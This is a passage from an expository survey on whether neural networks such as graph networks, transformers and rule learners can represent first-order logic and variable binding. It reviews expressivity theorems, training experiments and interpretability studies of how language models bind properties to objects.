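Every room then starts with the same vector and has two neighbours. In the first round, each room receives the same two messages, so the twelve vectors are still equal afterwards. The same reasoning applies to every later round. A readout does not help, because both houses have six rooms and therefore the same total. The network gives the same answer for both houses, but a first-order formula with three variables can distinguish them:

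∃y ∃z (Adjoins(x, y) ∧ Adjoins(y, z) ∧ Adjoins(z, x))

This formula means that one can leave x and return to it by going through three doors. It is true of every room in the second house and none in the first. Grohe explains that the objects have no identifiers, so the network can't detect where a message came from. This is a failure of variable binding, because the walk must end in the same room x where it began.

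The network fails to distinguish the two houses because their rooms are alike. If one room in each house had a stove, it would serve as a landmark, and the network would produce different vectors for the two houses after a few rounds. McCarthy's example of the pantry and closet does not require such a walk.

One can also give every object a random number at the start, which almost certainly serves as a unique name. The network can then follow a message from a room to its neighbour, on to another room and back again. Grohe reports a theorem that, for any property and any maximum size n, some network with random names computes the property with high probability on all graphs with up to n objects. In the proof, the network in effect contains a table of all graphs up to that size that have the property. The same complaint applies to this network as to a grounded formula, since a larger house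 may need a larger table. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) studies networks that receive identifiers as part of their input, and bounds the power of one class by first-order logic with counting and arithmetic.

In 2019 Christopher Morris and colleagues proposed higher-order graph networks, which keep a vector for every sequence of k objects instead of for every object. Two sequences exchange messages if they differ in one place. With k = 3, the initial vector for three rooms already records which of them adjoin, so the network can detect a ring of three from the start. Grohe shows that these networks can distinguish the same graphs as first-order logic with counting and k variables.

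The number of sequences the network must process grows quickly with their length, k. A house with 40 rooms has 64,000 sequences of three rooms and 2,560,000 sequences of four. No single k is enough for all graphs, because for every k there are two different graphs that the network cannot distinguish. For planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, k = 4 is enough. The floor plan of a single storey gives a planar graph.

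### Quantifying over positions in a text

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, so the simplest objects for its logic are the positions in the sequence. In this logic, closet(i) means that the token at position i is "closet", and i < j means that i comes before j. The quantifiers range over positions. For example, one can say that every "closet" in the text has a "bedroom" somewhere before it:

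∀i (closet(i) → ∃j (j < i ∧ bedroom(j)))

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, proved that a simplified kind of transformer matches this logic exactly. For every first-order sentence about tokens and their order, some transformer of this kind accepts exactly the texts that satisfy it, and every such transformer has a corresponding sentence. These transformers use "hard" attention, in which each attention head takes information from only one position, the leftmost or rightmost of those with the highest score. A mask lets each position attend only to positions on one side of it, and not to itself. There are no position codes.

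For the sentence about closets, two attention heads are enough:

1. From each position, the first head attends to the nearest earlier "bedroom". The result is 1 if there is one and 0 otherwise.
2. The ordinary units at each position mark every "closet" whose result is 0.
3. From the last position, a head without a mask attends to any marked position. The sentence is false if there is one and true if there is none.

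This transformer thus evaluates "there is" by finding a position to attend to, and "for every" by finding no exception. The graph network tested its sentence about closets in the same way, but with sums instead of attention.

The match has two limitations. First, this logic can't express that a text has an even number of tokens, though Yang and colleagues showed that adding suitable position codes removes this limitation. The second matters more for McCarthy's house. Word order isn't the same relation as adjoining, so a description of a house must name the rooms and list the pairs that adjoin. If the number of rooms is unlimited, so is the length of their names, and the transformer has to recognise when the same name occurs twice. But this simplified transformer can recognise only texts that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can also recognise, and no such machine can compare two names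 of unlimited length. So the exact match with first-order logic over positions in a text doesn't extend to first-order logic over the things the text describes.

### Soft attention and majorities

Real transformers use "soft" attention, which mixes information from many positions in proportion to their scores. As the text gets longer, each position's share gets smaller, so rounding becomes important. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) calculated in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* that with a standard 16-bit number format, a head can spread its attention evenly over about 100 million tokens before each share rounds to zero. With an 8-bit format, the limit is only about 2,000.

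To obtain a theorem about texts of any length, they let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the length, so that doubling the text adds only a constant number of bits. They proved that every transformer under this assumption computes some sentence of first-order logic with majority. This logic has an additional quantifier M, where Mi φ(i) means that at least half of the positions i satisfy φ. For example, it can describe texts that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

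Mi a(i) ∧ Mj b(j) ∧ ¬∃k ∃l (a(k) ∧ b(l) ∧ l < k)

At least half of the tokens are a's and at least half are b's, so there are equally many of each. The last part excludes any b that comes before an a. Ordinary quantifiers can't compare two unlimited quantities this way. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) notes that plain first-order logic, even with some arithmetic on positions, covers transformers with hard attention but not those with soft attention. Transformers with soft attention can therefore compute some properties that first-order logic can't express.

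The theorem gives only an upper bound, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences of the logic correspond to no transformer. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about precision. If the number of bits stays fixed while the text grows without limit, a soft-attention transformer is weaker than the hard-attention one. According to *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026), it matches a temporal logic that can express what occurred at some earlier position but lacks the operator "since", which the hard-attention transformer can express. Actual models have fixed precision, but their text lengths are also limited. With 16-bit numbers and texts of up to a few million tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal's assumption describes them better.

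A more general result covers sentences about rooms instead of positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey results that relate transformers to circuits of fixed depth. If the vectors can get longer as the input does, transformers of fixed depth can compute everything that such circuits can, including the truth of any fixed first-order sentence about a floor plan written as text. But larger houses then need longer vectors, and therefore new weights. The result for graph networks is stronger in this respect, because a single set of weights works for houses of every size.

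### What written steps add

Without a chain of thought, a transformer has the same number of layers for every input, but some tasks seem to need more steps as the input gets longer. One example is finding the final order of five different cups in a row after a long list of rearrangements. The natural method is to apply the rearrangements one at a time. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that no circuit of the relevant fixed-depth kind can find the final order, but *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer can if the number of steps it writes is proportional to the length of the list.

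*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how the number of chain-of-thought steps affects what a transformer can compute. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can recognise any pattern that a machine with fixed memory can. If it grows polynomially, for example as the square or cube of the length, transformers can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

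The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording its state, the symbol it writes and the direction in which it moves. To find the symbol that the machine reads next, the transformer does the following:

1. It adds up all the earlier moves to find the machine's present place on the tape.
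2. It attends to the most recent step at which the machine was in that place.
3. It copies the symbol that the machine wrote there.

The written text serves as the tape. This goes beyond first-order logic. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that polynomial time corresponds to first-order logic with recursion added, if the objects are ordered. A statement such as "one can walk from the kitchen to the attic" needs recursion because no first-order sentence covers routes of every length.

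A transformer with no limit on its number of steps can simulate any Turing machine. Earlier proofs assumed a form of hard attention and unlimited precision. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, Jiang and colleagues proved the result in 2026 for ordinary soft attention with precision that grows logarithmically. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that such theorems don't show that training teaches a transformer to use its steps well.

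### One sentence or any sentence

Whether a network can handle first-order logic depends on whether the logical sentence is fixed in advance. As with grounding, checking a sentence with k variables in a house of n rooms means trying at most n^k combinations. If the sentence is fixed, k is constant, so the work grows fairly slowly as rooms are added.

If the sentence is part of the input, however, it can have any number of variables. With 20 variables, even a house with two rooms has about a million combinations, and each further variable doubles the number. Judging arbitrary first-order sentences on finite structures is PSPACE-complete: a computer can do it with memory polynomial in the length of the input, and it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved within such a limit. A result that Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer published in 1973 implies that the problem is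 this hard even when the domain has only two objects.

No transformer with a fixed depth, fixed weights and logarithmic precision can therefore judge every sentence correctly without written steps. Whatever such a transformer computes, a computer can compute with memory that grows only logarithmically, and complexity theorists have proved that logarithmic memory cannot do everything that polynomial memory can. This conclusion does not depend on a conjecture, unlike the one about the cups. (By contrast, Kolaitis and Sengupta reported in August 2026 that nobody had proved that circuits of this fixed-depth kind are weaker than polynomial time.)

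A transformer can determine whether any sentence is true of any finite house by working through the combinations in writing, though this may take exponentially many steps. If polynomial memory is more powerful than polynomial time, as nearly all complexity theorists believe, no method can always avoid such long computations, including a conventional logic program. The theorem therefore rules out a transformer that answers every such question in one pass, but not one that writes out its reasoning first.

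Deciding whether a sentence is valid, meaning true in every possible structure, is harder still. Church and Turing showed that no general method can do this, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that the same holds when only finite structures are considered. A program can, however, search through all proofs in turn. It will eventually find a proof if the sentence is true in every structure, finite or infinite, but otherwise it may search forever. A transformer with unlimited steps can carry out the same search, so undecidability gives no reason to prefer symbolic systems.

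### Is there a "theoretical limit"?

Graph networks and hard-attention transformers both go beyond propositional logic, though neither architecture covers all of first-order logic in a single pass. The graph network for closets computes whether a sentence that no propositional formula can match is true in any given finite structure. The hard-attention transformer does the same for every first-order sentence about the order of tokens. If representing a sentence means computing its truth in this way, d'Avila Garcez was wrong to suggest in 2025 that networks "always grounded on data" may be unable to represent first-order logic.

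In another footnote to his article, he describes first-order sentences as representing infinite domains and notes that systems usually ground them in particular instances. This suggests a possible reply. Every house that a network receives is finite, so the network's input is only a list of grounded facts. For houses with ten rooms, the graph network and the grounded formula with 90 alternatives compute exactly the same thing.

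This is true for each size separately, but adding an eleventh room requires a new formula, while the network keeps the same weights. The reply would also apply to conventional software. A database program that checks "every closet adjoins a bedroom" receives only finite tables, but its query still contains quantifiers.

Infinite domains are a better reason for doubt, because a graph network cannot take all the natural numbers as input, and testing a rule on many finite examples does not prove it for all numbers. But a symbolic prover doesn't inspect infinitely many numbers either. It derives finite sentences from other finite sentences, and a transformer can do the same, since it can imitate any program given enough written steps. D'Avila Garcez objects that symbolic input and output don't make a language model neurosymbolic. That may be a reasonable definition, but it does not show that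 the network cannot do the derivation. In a chain of thought, the network computes each new symbol, and the surrounding program only selects it and adds it to the text.

McCarthy might also require that the variables and predicates be identifiable inside the network, as he did in 2005. The networks of Barceló and colleagues largely meet this requirement. One number in each room's vector stands for "has a kitchen next door", and because every room uses the same weights, any room can take the place of x. But these networks were constructed for a proof, with those numbers built in, and a trained network that gives the same answers may not have them.

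## What networks learn about relations and rules from examples

Graph networks with suitable weights can identify McCarthy's pantry and closet in a house of any size, but the proof uses weights set by hand. Training experiments are needed to find out whether a network can learn such weights from examples, and whether what it learns still holds for larger houses or longer chains of reasoning.

### Labelling the rooms of a floor plan

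In *Room Classification on Floor Plan Graphs using Graph Neural Networks*, Paudel, Dhakal and Bhattarai (2021) came close to running McCarthy's own test. They turned 143,184 floor plans from Japanese property listings into graphs, linking any two rooms that lie close together. The input for each room is six numbers: its area, length, width and number of doors, whether it lies inside another room, and whether another room lies inside it. They trained the network on 120,000 plans to assign each room one of eight types, then tested it on the rest.

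For comparison, they trained an ordinary network that receives the six numbers for one room but no links. McCarthy called this kind of input unary.

| Network | Receives links | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | no | 65.7% |
| Graph attention network | yes | 52.5% |
| Graph convolutional network | yes | 54.9% |
| GraphSAGE | yes | 80.3% |
| Topology adaptive graph network | yes | 81.1% |

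With the better designs, the links add about 15 percentage points. But the other two graph networks did worse than the network without links, which surprised Paudel and colleagues. They probably did worse because they blend a room's own features with its neighbours' before applying the weights, which makes a small room beside a large one look like a medium-sized room. GraphSAGE keeps a room's features separate from its neighbours', as does the hand-built network for the pantry.

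A result from *MSD* (2024), a collection of Swiss floor plans, fits this explanation. There, a graph attention network, the weakest design in the table, labels 89.3% of rooms correctly on validation data. This version adds each room's original features again just before the final step. It also receives more information as input, including each room's zone type and each door's type, so the two accuracies aren't directly comparable.

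Abouagour and Garyfallidis (2025), in *ResPlan*, trained similar networks on 17,000 South Asian homes with five room types. GraphSAGE reached 95.1%, compared with 91.4% for a random forest, a standard method that combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest is a demanding baseline because its inputs already include the number of links each room has and some statistics about its neighbours' areas. The network's 3.7-point gain is therefore over relational features that people had designed. It gained most on kitchens and bathrooms, which are hard to tell from other rooms by size.

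When Abouagour and Garyfallidis removed all the features and left only the links, accuracy fell to 34.0%. The accompanying score for the five types is exactly what a network would get by giving every room the same label. As with the six rooms in a ring, all the vectors start out the same, and they stay the same if the network averages the messages from neighbours instead of adding them, even when rooms have different numbers of doors.

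The accuracies also depend heavily on where the homes are. Using eight features that three datasets had in common, a network trained and tested on South Asian homes was right 92.6% of the time. The same network scored 64.9% on Chinese homes and 32.2% on Swiss ones. A network trained on Swiss homes scored only 19.0% on South Asian homes, less than it would have scored by giving every room the same label. The networks had evidently learned a great deal about room sizes and typical layouts, which differ between countries even though the definition of a butler's pantry does not.

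These experiments show that networks can learn to use the links between rooms, but not how well they handle the hardest part of McCarthy's test, which is rooms that can be identified only from their neighbours. Paudel and colleagues report accuracy for all rooms together, and none of the five room types in the later study is defined by what is next to it.

### Comparing every pair of objects

A floor plan graph tells the network which rooms are related. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, studied a harder case, in which the network has to work out the relations from a picture. Their relation network computes its answer as

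answer = f( Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q) ), summed over all pairs of objects

Here q encodes the question, and f and g are small ordinary networks. The network applies g, with the same weights, to every pair. Its input does not identify the objects. It divides the picture into a grid and treats each cell as an object, whether the cell contains a cube, part of a cube or only background.

To isolate the effect of this design, Santoro and colleagues made 10,000 simple pictures, each with six squares or circles in different colours. Some questions about the pictures concerned a single object, such as the shape of the red one, and others were relational, such as the shape of the object farthest from the red one. They trained two networks on the same pictures with the same image-processing layers. One network had a module that then compared pairs, and the other replaced this module with an ordinary network that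 had more weights.

Both networks answered over 94% of the questions about single objects correctly. The relation network also exceeded 94% on relational questions, but the ordinary network stopped improving at 63%. On questions about the closest or farthest object, the ordinary network scored 52.3%, hardly better than guessing between "square" and "circle".

The ordinary network has difficulty because it receives all the objects at once and has to learn the same comparison separately for every pair of positions. The animal network of the 1980s had the same weakness. When the weights are shared, every pair in every picture helps train the same function g.

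Santoro and colleagues also tested the design on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions such as whether any rubber object is as large as the yellow cylinder. The relation network answered 95.5% correctly, compared with 92.6% for people and 68.5% for the best earlier network of its kind. But part of this improvement came from better training. On questions that compare two objects' attributes, the earlier network had scored 52.3%. Santoro and colleagues retrained it with better settings and raised this to 75.4%, about halfway to the relation network's 97.1%. The older architecture was therefore less limited than its published score suggested.

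The test scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, so these results don't show whether the comparison would still work with many more objects. Comparing all pairs became standard through the transformer, introduced the same year, whose attention also does this.

### Systems that can learn only general rules

Some researchers have restricted what a network can learn, so that every solution it finds applies to any object. Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette did this in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*. They also discussed an ordinary modern network that the programmer Joel Grus had trained to play "Fizz-Buzz", in which players replace multiples of 3 with "Fizz" and multiples of 5 with "Buzz". The network learned from numbers between about 100 and 1,024 but made mistakes on numbers below 100. Evans and Grefenstette attributed the mistakes to McCarthy's "propositional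 fixation", meaning that the network remembers instances and misses the general rule.

The failure is closer to the one Marcus described, in which a network trained on even numbers doesn't extend a rule to odd ones. It isn't the limitation McCarthy meant, because being a multiple of 3 is a property of a single number, so a network whose inputs are unary predicates has all the information it needs. The training data may also have contributed. Grus wrote each number as ten binary digits, and the first three are always 0 for numbers below 100. Fewer than 30 of the more than 900 training numbers start with three 0s.

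The system that Evans and Grefenstette built learns a logic program by gradient descent:

1. A person supplies a template, which specifies the form of the rules and how many extra predicates the system may invent.
2. The system lists every rule that fits the template and gives each one a weight.
3. It applies all the rules to the known facts, counting each rule in proportion to its weight, and compares the conclusions with the examples.
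4. Backpropagation adjusts the weights, and the rules with high weights at the end form the program.

The system learned a correct definition of "Fizz" from the numbers 0 to 6. Under this definition, 0 is a Fizz number, and so is any number three greater than a Fizz number. The system had to construct "three greater" itself from the relation "one greater". Because the rules contain variables and no particular numbers, they hold for numbers of any size.

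Training often fails to find the rules. Only 10% of runs from random starting weights learned "Fizz", and about half learned which points in a graph are next to a red one. Evans and Grefenstette could repeat the training and keep the run with the lowest error on the training examples, which is safe because the system can't memorise individual cases. The method also needs so much memory that they limited it to predicates with at most two arguments.

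Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019) needed no rule templates in *Neural Logic Machines*. Their network stores truth values for properties in a table with an entry for each object, and truth values for relations in tables with an entry for each pair or triple of objects. Each layer applies the same small network to every entry of a table. To turn a relation between two objects into a property of the first, the layer takes the highest value over all second objects for "there is" and the lowest for "for every". The number of weights doesn't depend on the number of objects, so a network trained on problems with few objects can run on problems with more.

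Two of the tasks correspond closely to McCarthy's closet, which adjoins a bedroom and nothing else. In one, the network has to find the points of a graph that link to a red point, and in the other, the points with exactly one outgoing link. Dong and colleagues trained the network on graphs of 10 points and tested it on graphs of 50. They compared it with a memory network, which stores the facts as a list and looks them up in several rounds.

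| Task | Training size | Test size | Memory network | Neural Logic Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a link to a red point | 10 | 50 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Has exactly one outgoing link | 10 | 50 | 78.6% | 100% |
| Has a father in the family tree | 20 | 100 | 59.8% | 100% |
| Rearrange blocks into a target pattern | up to 12 | 50 | 0% | 100% |

The memory network had scored 99.9% on the question about fathers for families of 20, so its fall to 59.8% shows that it failed to generalise to larger families. The Neural Logic Machine's results are evidence against d'Avila Garcez's suggestion that a network trained on data is confined to the cases in the data, although perfect test scores don't prove that the machine is right for every size.

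The number of layers limits how many steps of inference the network can take, and the tables restrict it to fewer than about a thousand objects. Training was also difficult. For some tasks, including the one with blocks, Dong and colleagues had to arrange the examples from easy to hard.

### "For every" as an average

Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, add logical sentences to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, without changing the network's architecture. Each object is a vector, and each predicate is a small network that turns a vector into a truth value between 0 and 1. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb explained in 2020 that the perceived inability of networks to represent full first-order logic prompted this approach.

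Suppose the rule is "every closet is small." If c is the truth value of "closet" for a room and s is the truth value of "small" for that room, a common formula for "if closet, then small" is 1 − c + c·s.

| Room | Closet | Small | If closet, then small |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| r2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| r3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

A simple way to compute "for every" is to average the values, which gives (0.91 + 0.92 + 0.28)/3, or about 0.70. The loss for this rule is the distance from full truth, about 0.30. Most of it comes from r3, a large room that the network classifies as a closet. Training can reduce the loss by lowering r3's value for "closet" or, if that fits the data, raising its value for "small".

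The average has one term for each listed room, so computing it grounds the quantifier. It is also less strict than logic, since one clear exception among 1,000 rooms makes the sentence false but lowers the average only to 0.999.

Taking the minimum instead, as Neural Logic Machines do, would give 0.28 here and make exceptions count fully, but it still requires a list of instances. *Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020) also uses the minimum, and states that its system treats each grounding of a formula as a proposition.

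However, one can apply the trained network for "closet" to a room that was not in the loss. The rule may hold for that room too, but it is not guaranteed to, because the loss penalises exceptions only among the listed rooms.

### Transformers that learn to apply stated rules

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, gave a transformer rules in English and trained it to apply them, whereas the networks in the experiments so far had to discover a rule. A typical problem states that Bob is big, that big people are rough and that all rough people are green, and then asks whether Bob is green. A program randomly generates up to 16 facts and nine rules for each problem, so the model can't succeed by memorising rules and has to learn how to combine them. It answers "true" or "false" in one pass, without writing any intermediate steps.

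Clark and colleagues trained separate copies of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on problems with chains of different maximum lengths. All of them answered at least 99% of new problems of their own kind correctly. Their results on longer chains differed greatly:

| Longest chain in training | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 71.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% |
| 3 steps | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
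| 5 steps | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

Scores below 50% are worse than guessing, probably because most questions with long chains have the answer "true", and a model that can't find the proof tends to answer "false".

The models also handled some new subjects. The model trained on five-step chains made one mistake in 80 questions on a puzzle, credited to McCarthy, about birds that can fly unless they are abnormal. The same model scored only 76.7% on a set of 12 rules about an electric circuit, while a model trained on one-step problems scored 97.5%. Clark and colleagues traced most of the errors to a form of question that was very rare in the training data. When they had people rephrase the rules in more natural English, the score fell to 66.6%, but it rose to 98.8% once the training data included rephrased rules.

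These rules are simpler than McCarthy's examples because each has at most one variable. One variable is enough to express "anyone who likes the cat is furry", but "anyone who likes a furry animal is kind" needs a second variable for the animal. "A closet adjoins a bedroom" also needs two variables, so it is excluded too.

### The statistical shortcut

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that high scores on new problems from the same generator can be misleading. They used BERT, a transformer from 2018, and an even simpler task of the same general kind. Its problems are purely propositional, take at most six steps, and contain only statements about one person, Alice.

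Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT can solve every problem in the set. They set the weights by hand so that one layer processes the text and each later layer carries out one step of inference, and this version made no mistakes. They then trained an ordinary BERT on problems from two generators. One selects facts and rules at random and computes which statements follow. The other first assigns truth values to the statements and then selects rules that fit. Both generators can produce every problem in the set, but with different frequencies.

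After training on problems from the first generator, BERT correctly answered 95.5% of six-step problems from that generator, but only 57.3% of those from the second. When it was trained on the second generator and tested on the first, it answered only 53.0% of two-step problems correctly. After training on both, it scored 95.6% on six-step problems of the same kinds, but 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues made a small change to the second generator.

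Part of the explanation is that BERT had learned to use the number of rules. The more rules a problem has, the more statements one can usually prove. The answer was "true" for 92.7% of the 80-rule problems from the first generator, so a model can do well on them by counting rules. Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the data so that, for problems with up to 80 rules, the number of rules gave no information about the answer. This raised the score on six-step problems from the second generator from 57.3% to 68.1%.

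They couldn't remove every such clue. The number of facts and the average length of the rules are also informative, and combinations of clues are even more informative. Balancing just one combination of three clues would have required generating at least 55 times as many problems.

BERT failed at propositional logic, so this result should not be cited as an example of the propositional fixation. A theory that networks handle propositions well and have trouble only with quantifiers doesn't predict it. The result also weakens the evidence from Clark and colleagues, because most of their tests used problems from the same generator as the training data. Their results on longer chains and new subjects are harder to explain by a simple count, but shortcuts may have contributed to those too.

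### Architecture or training data?

Santoro and colleagues blamed the architecture for the failures they observed. They had good grounds, because their experiment with coloured shapes used identical pictures and varied only the pairwise module. Zhang and colleagues also had good grounds for blaming the data, because they varied the data while keeping BERT's architecture the same, and the hand-set weights had already shown that the architecture was sufficient. Clark and colleagues also isolated the effect of the data when they compared two-step and three-step training. Adding the third step to the training problems raised accuracy on five-step chains from 37.2% to 97.6%.

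The floor plan results are harder to interpret. The difference between GraphSAGE and the network without links is due to the architecture and the input it can accept, while the poor results in other countries came from a change in the data.

Evans and Grefenstette varied both in one experiment. They trained their rule learner and an ordinary network to look at pairs of handwritten digits and decide whether the left number was smaller. Both systems received the output of the same digit recogniser. The ordinary network learned the task reliably when the training data included every pair of numbers. The researchers then withheld some pairs entirely, so that a system might see that 2 is less than 3 and 3 is less than 4 but never see 2 with 4. The ordinary network got steadily worse as they withheld more pairs, whereas the rule learner still did well with 70% of the pairs missing.

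Either supplying complete data or using a different architecture therefore fixed the ordinary network's failure. Many functions fit a limited set of examples, and a network without built-in restrictions may learn one that gives wrong answers on other inputs. More varied examples rule out some of these functions, and a restricted architecture rules out others before training begins.

A network's earlier training also affects how easily it learns rules. Clark and colleagues replaced every word in their problems with a random one, always using the same replacement for the same word. This left the logic unchanged but made the sentences ungrammatical. RoBERTa's accuracy after training fell from 99.3% to 83.3%, so its previous training on ordinary text had made the rules easier to learn.

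For models with a lot of such training, built-in structure seems to help less. Lappin's *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (2025) reviewed attempts to add grammatical structure to BERT and RoBERTa and found that most improved accuracy by only one or two percentage points. Across the broader set of networks with built-in symbolic structure, the gains tended to shrink as training data grew. Lappin found larger gains when a network passed the problem to a separate symbolic solver. But the language tasks in these comparisons, such as judging whether a sentence is acceptable, rarely require a model to apply a rule to many more objects than it was trained on, and Neural Logic Machines had their greatest advantage on tasks that do.

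## How language models keep track of which property belongs to which object

BERT scored high on logic puzzles partly by counting the rules in each one, so a test score doesn't show whether a language model ties properties to objects. To find out, researchers examine the model's activations, the vectors it computes at each token in each layer. They have found several mechanisms that perform some of the functions of variable binding, although nobody designed them.

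### Copying activations from one prompt to another

One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact about the text from the model's activations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) used probes on two early transformers, BART and T5, to recover the current properties and relations of the things described in a text. But a probe can also detect information that the model never uses.

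Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information found in its activations. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies some activations from one run into the other, and lets the model finish its answer. A hypothesis about what those activations represent passes a fairly strict test if it correctly predicts the new answer and if substituting random vectors of the same size has no effect.

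### Two people and two cities

Suppose a prompt states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. A model asked which city Bob lives in should answer "Bangkok". The model's weights can encode that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but the link between Bob and Thailand appears only in the prompt, so the model has to represent that link in its activations.

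Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model LLaMA-30b marks the two members of each pair with matching labels, which they call binding IDs. Each label is a vector that the model adds to the vector for the person or country. If p stands for the people's labels and c for the countries', the example looks like this:

| Token | Activation | After swapping the countries' labels |
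|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice + p₁ | Alice + p₁ |
| France | France + c₁ | France + c₂ |
| Bob | Bob + p₂ | Bob + p₂ |
| Thailand | Thailand + c₂ | Thailand + c₁ |

To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose label matches his. That country is Thailand in the middle column and France in the last column, so the model should now answer "Paris".

Feng and Steinhardt tested three predictions:

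1. If they replace the activations for France with those for, say, Italy from the first sentence of another prompt, Alice should move to Rome and Bob should stay in Bangkok. The model's answers changed in this way.
2. The labels should determine the answer, and the tokens' positions should not. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position codes so that Alice and Bob changed places, the answers hardly changed.
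3. Swapping the labels should swap the cities. To find the difference between c₂ and c₁, they averaged over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They then added this difference to France and subtracted it from Thailand.

This is how often the model still gave the answer that the original sentences support:

| Labels swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
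|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of labels restored the original pairs, and accuracy recovered. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher.

Addition alone works in a transformer because each token has its own vector. It would fail in Smolensky's tensor product, where all the bindings share one grid, because the eight vectors in the middle column add up to the same total no matter who lives where. The transformer does multiply vectors, but only later, when attention compares a query with the keys, and Feng and Steinhardt suggest that some attention heads compare labels this way. Among the hand-built networks, SHRUTI is more like the transformer, because it links an object to a place by making both fire at the same moment in a cycle.

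The labels also have to differ enough from each other to work, much as tensor products need role vectors at right angles to give exact answers. In a smaller model, LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with mixtures of them. Most mixtures worked, but accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, when the labels of the two pairs were nearly equal.

The labels don't depend much on the subject matter. In a task with three people and three countries, labels taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own labels and about a third for guessing. Labels from a task with longer attributes gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model in the two families they studied, and it was more reliable in larger models. But they found a question-answering task in which the model binds properties to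 objects in another way, and they tested only two or three pairs at a time.

### Twenty pairs instead of two

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. One of their examples uses two prompts, each of which lists four people with the food or drink they love and then asks about one of them:

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
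|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Person in the question | Tim | Ann |

They copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the original one, just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer depends on what this activation represents:

| What the activation represents | New answer |
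|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

With 20 groups of items, Gemma-2-2b relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, position explained only about 20% of its answers, and many of the other answers came from groups near the correct one. The model made up for much of this imprecision by using the name and the pointer. Earlier experiments with two or three pairs were very unlikely to reveal this problem, because nearly every pair in such a short list is the first or the last.

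"Position" here means the pair's number in the list, so this finding is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's result that shifting the tokens' position codes changes little. The label that Feng and Steinhardt describe for each pair may represent that number.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the probability of each possible answer after patching. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the model, the formula scored about 0.95. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 scored by treating all the answers as equally likely.

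A transformer of this kind needs the pointer for some questions because its attention runs only from later tokens to earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "tea" can therefore include information about Tim, but not the reverse. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model can't search for a name whose vector includes "tea", so it first has to find a pointer to Tim. A logical database can answer both this question and "What does Tim love?" in the same way, from the single stored fact Loves(Tim, tea).

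Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences between the groups. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the signal for position almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the signal for the name weakened too. They suggest this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for the order of the pairs and the identity of the queried item in separate parts of the calculation that matches queries with keys. *Bucketing the Good Apples* sorts the inputs of a similar task into those that a proposed mechanism explains well and those that it doesn't, since a mechanism with a high average score may still be wrong for some of them.

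### Reading statements from the activations

If bound tokens have similar labels, researchers should be able to reconstruct the facts in a prompt without asking the model anything. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", their method first detects the names and jobs at individual tokens. It then compares the tokens within the part of the activations that represents binding, where "Greg" is similar to "nurse" but not to "physicist", and produces the statements WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

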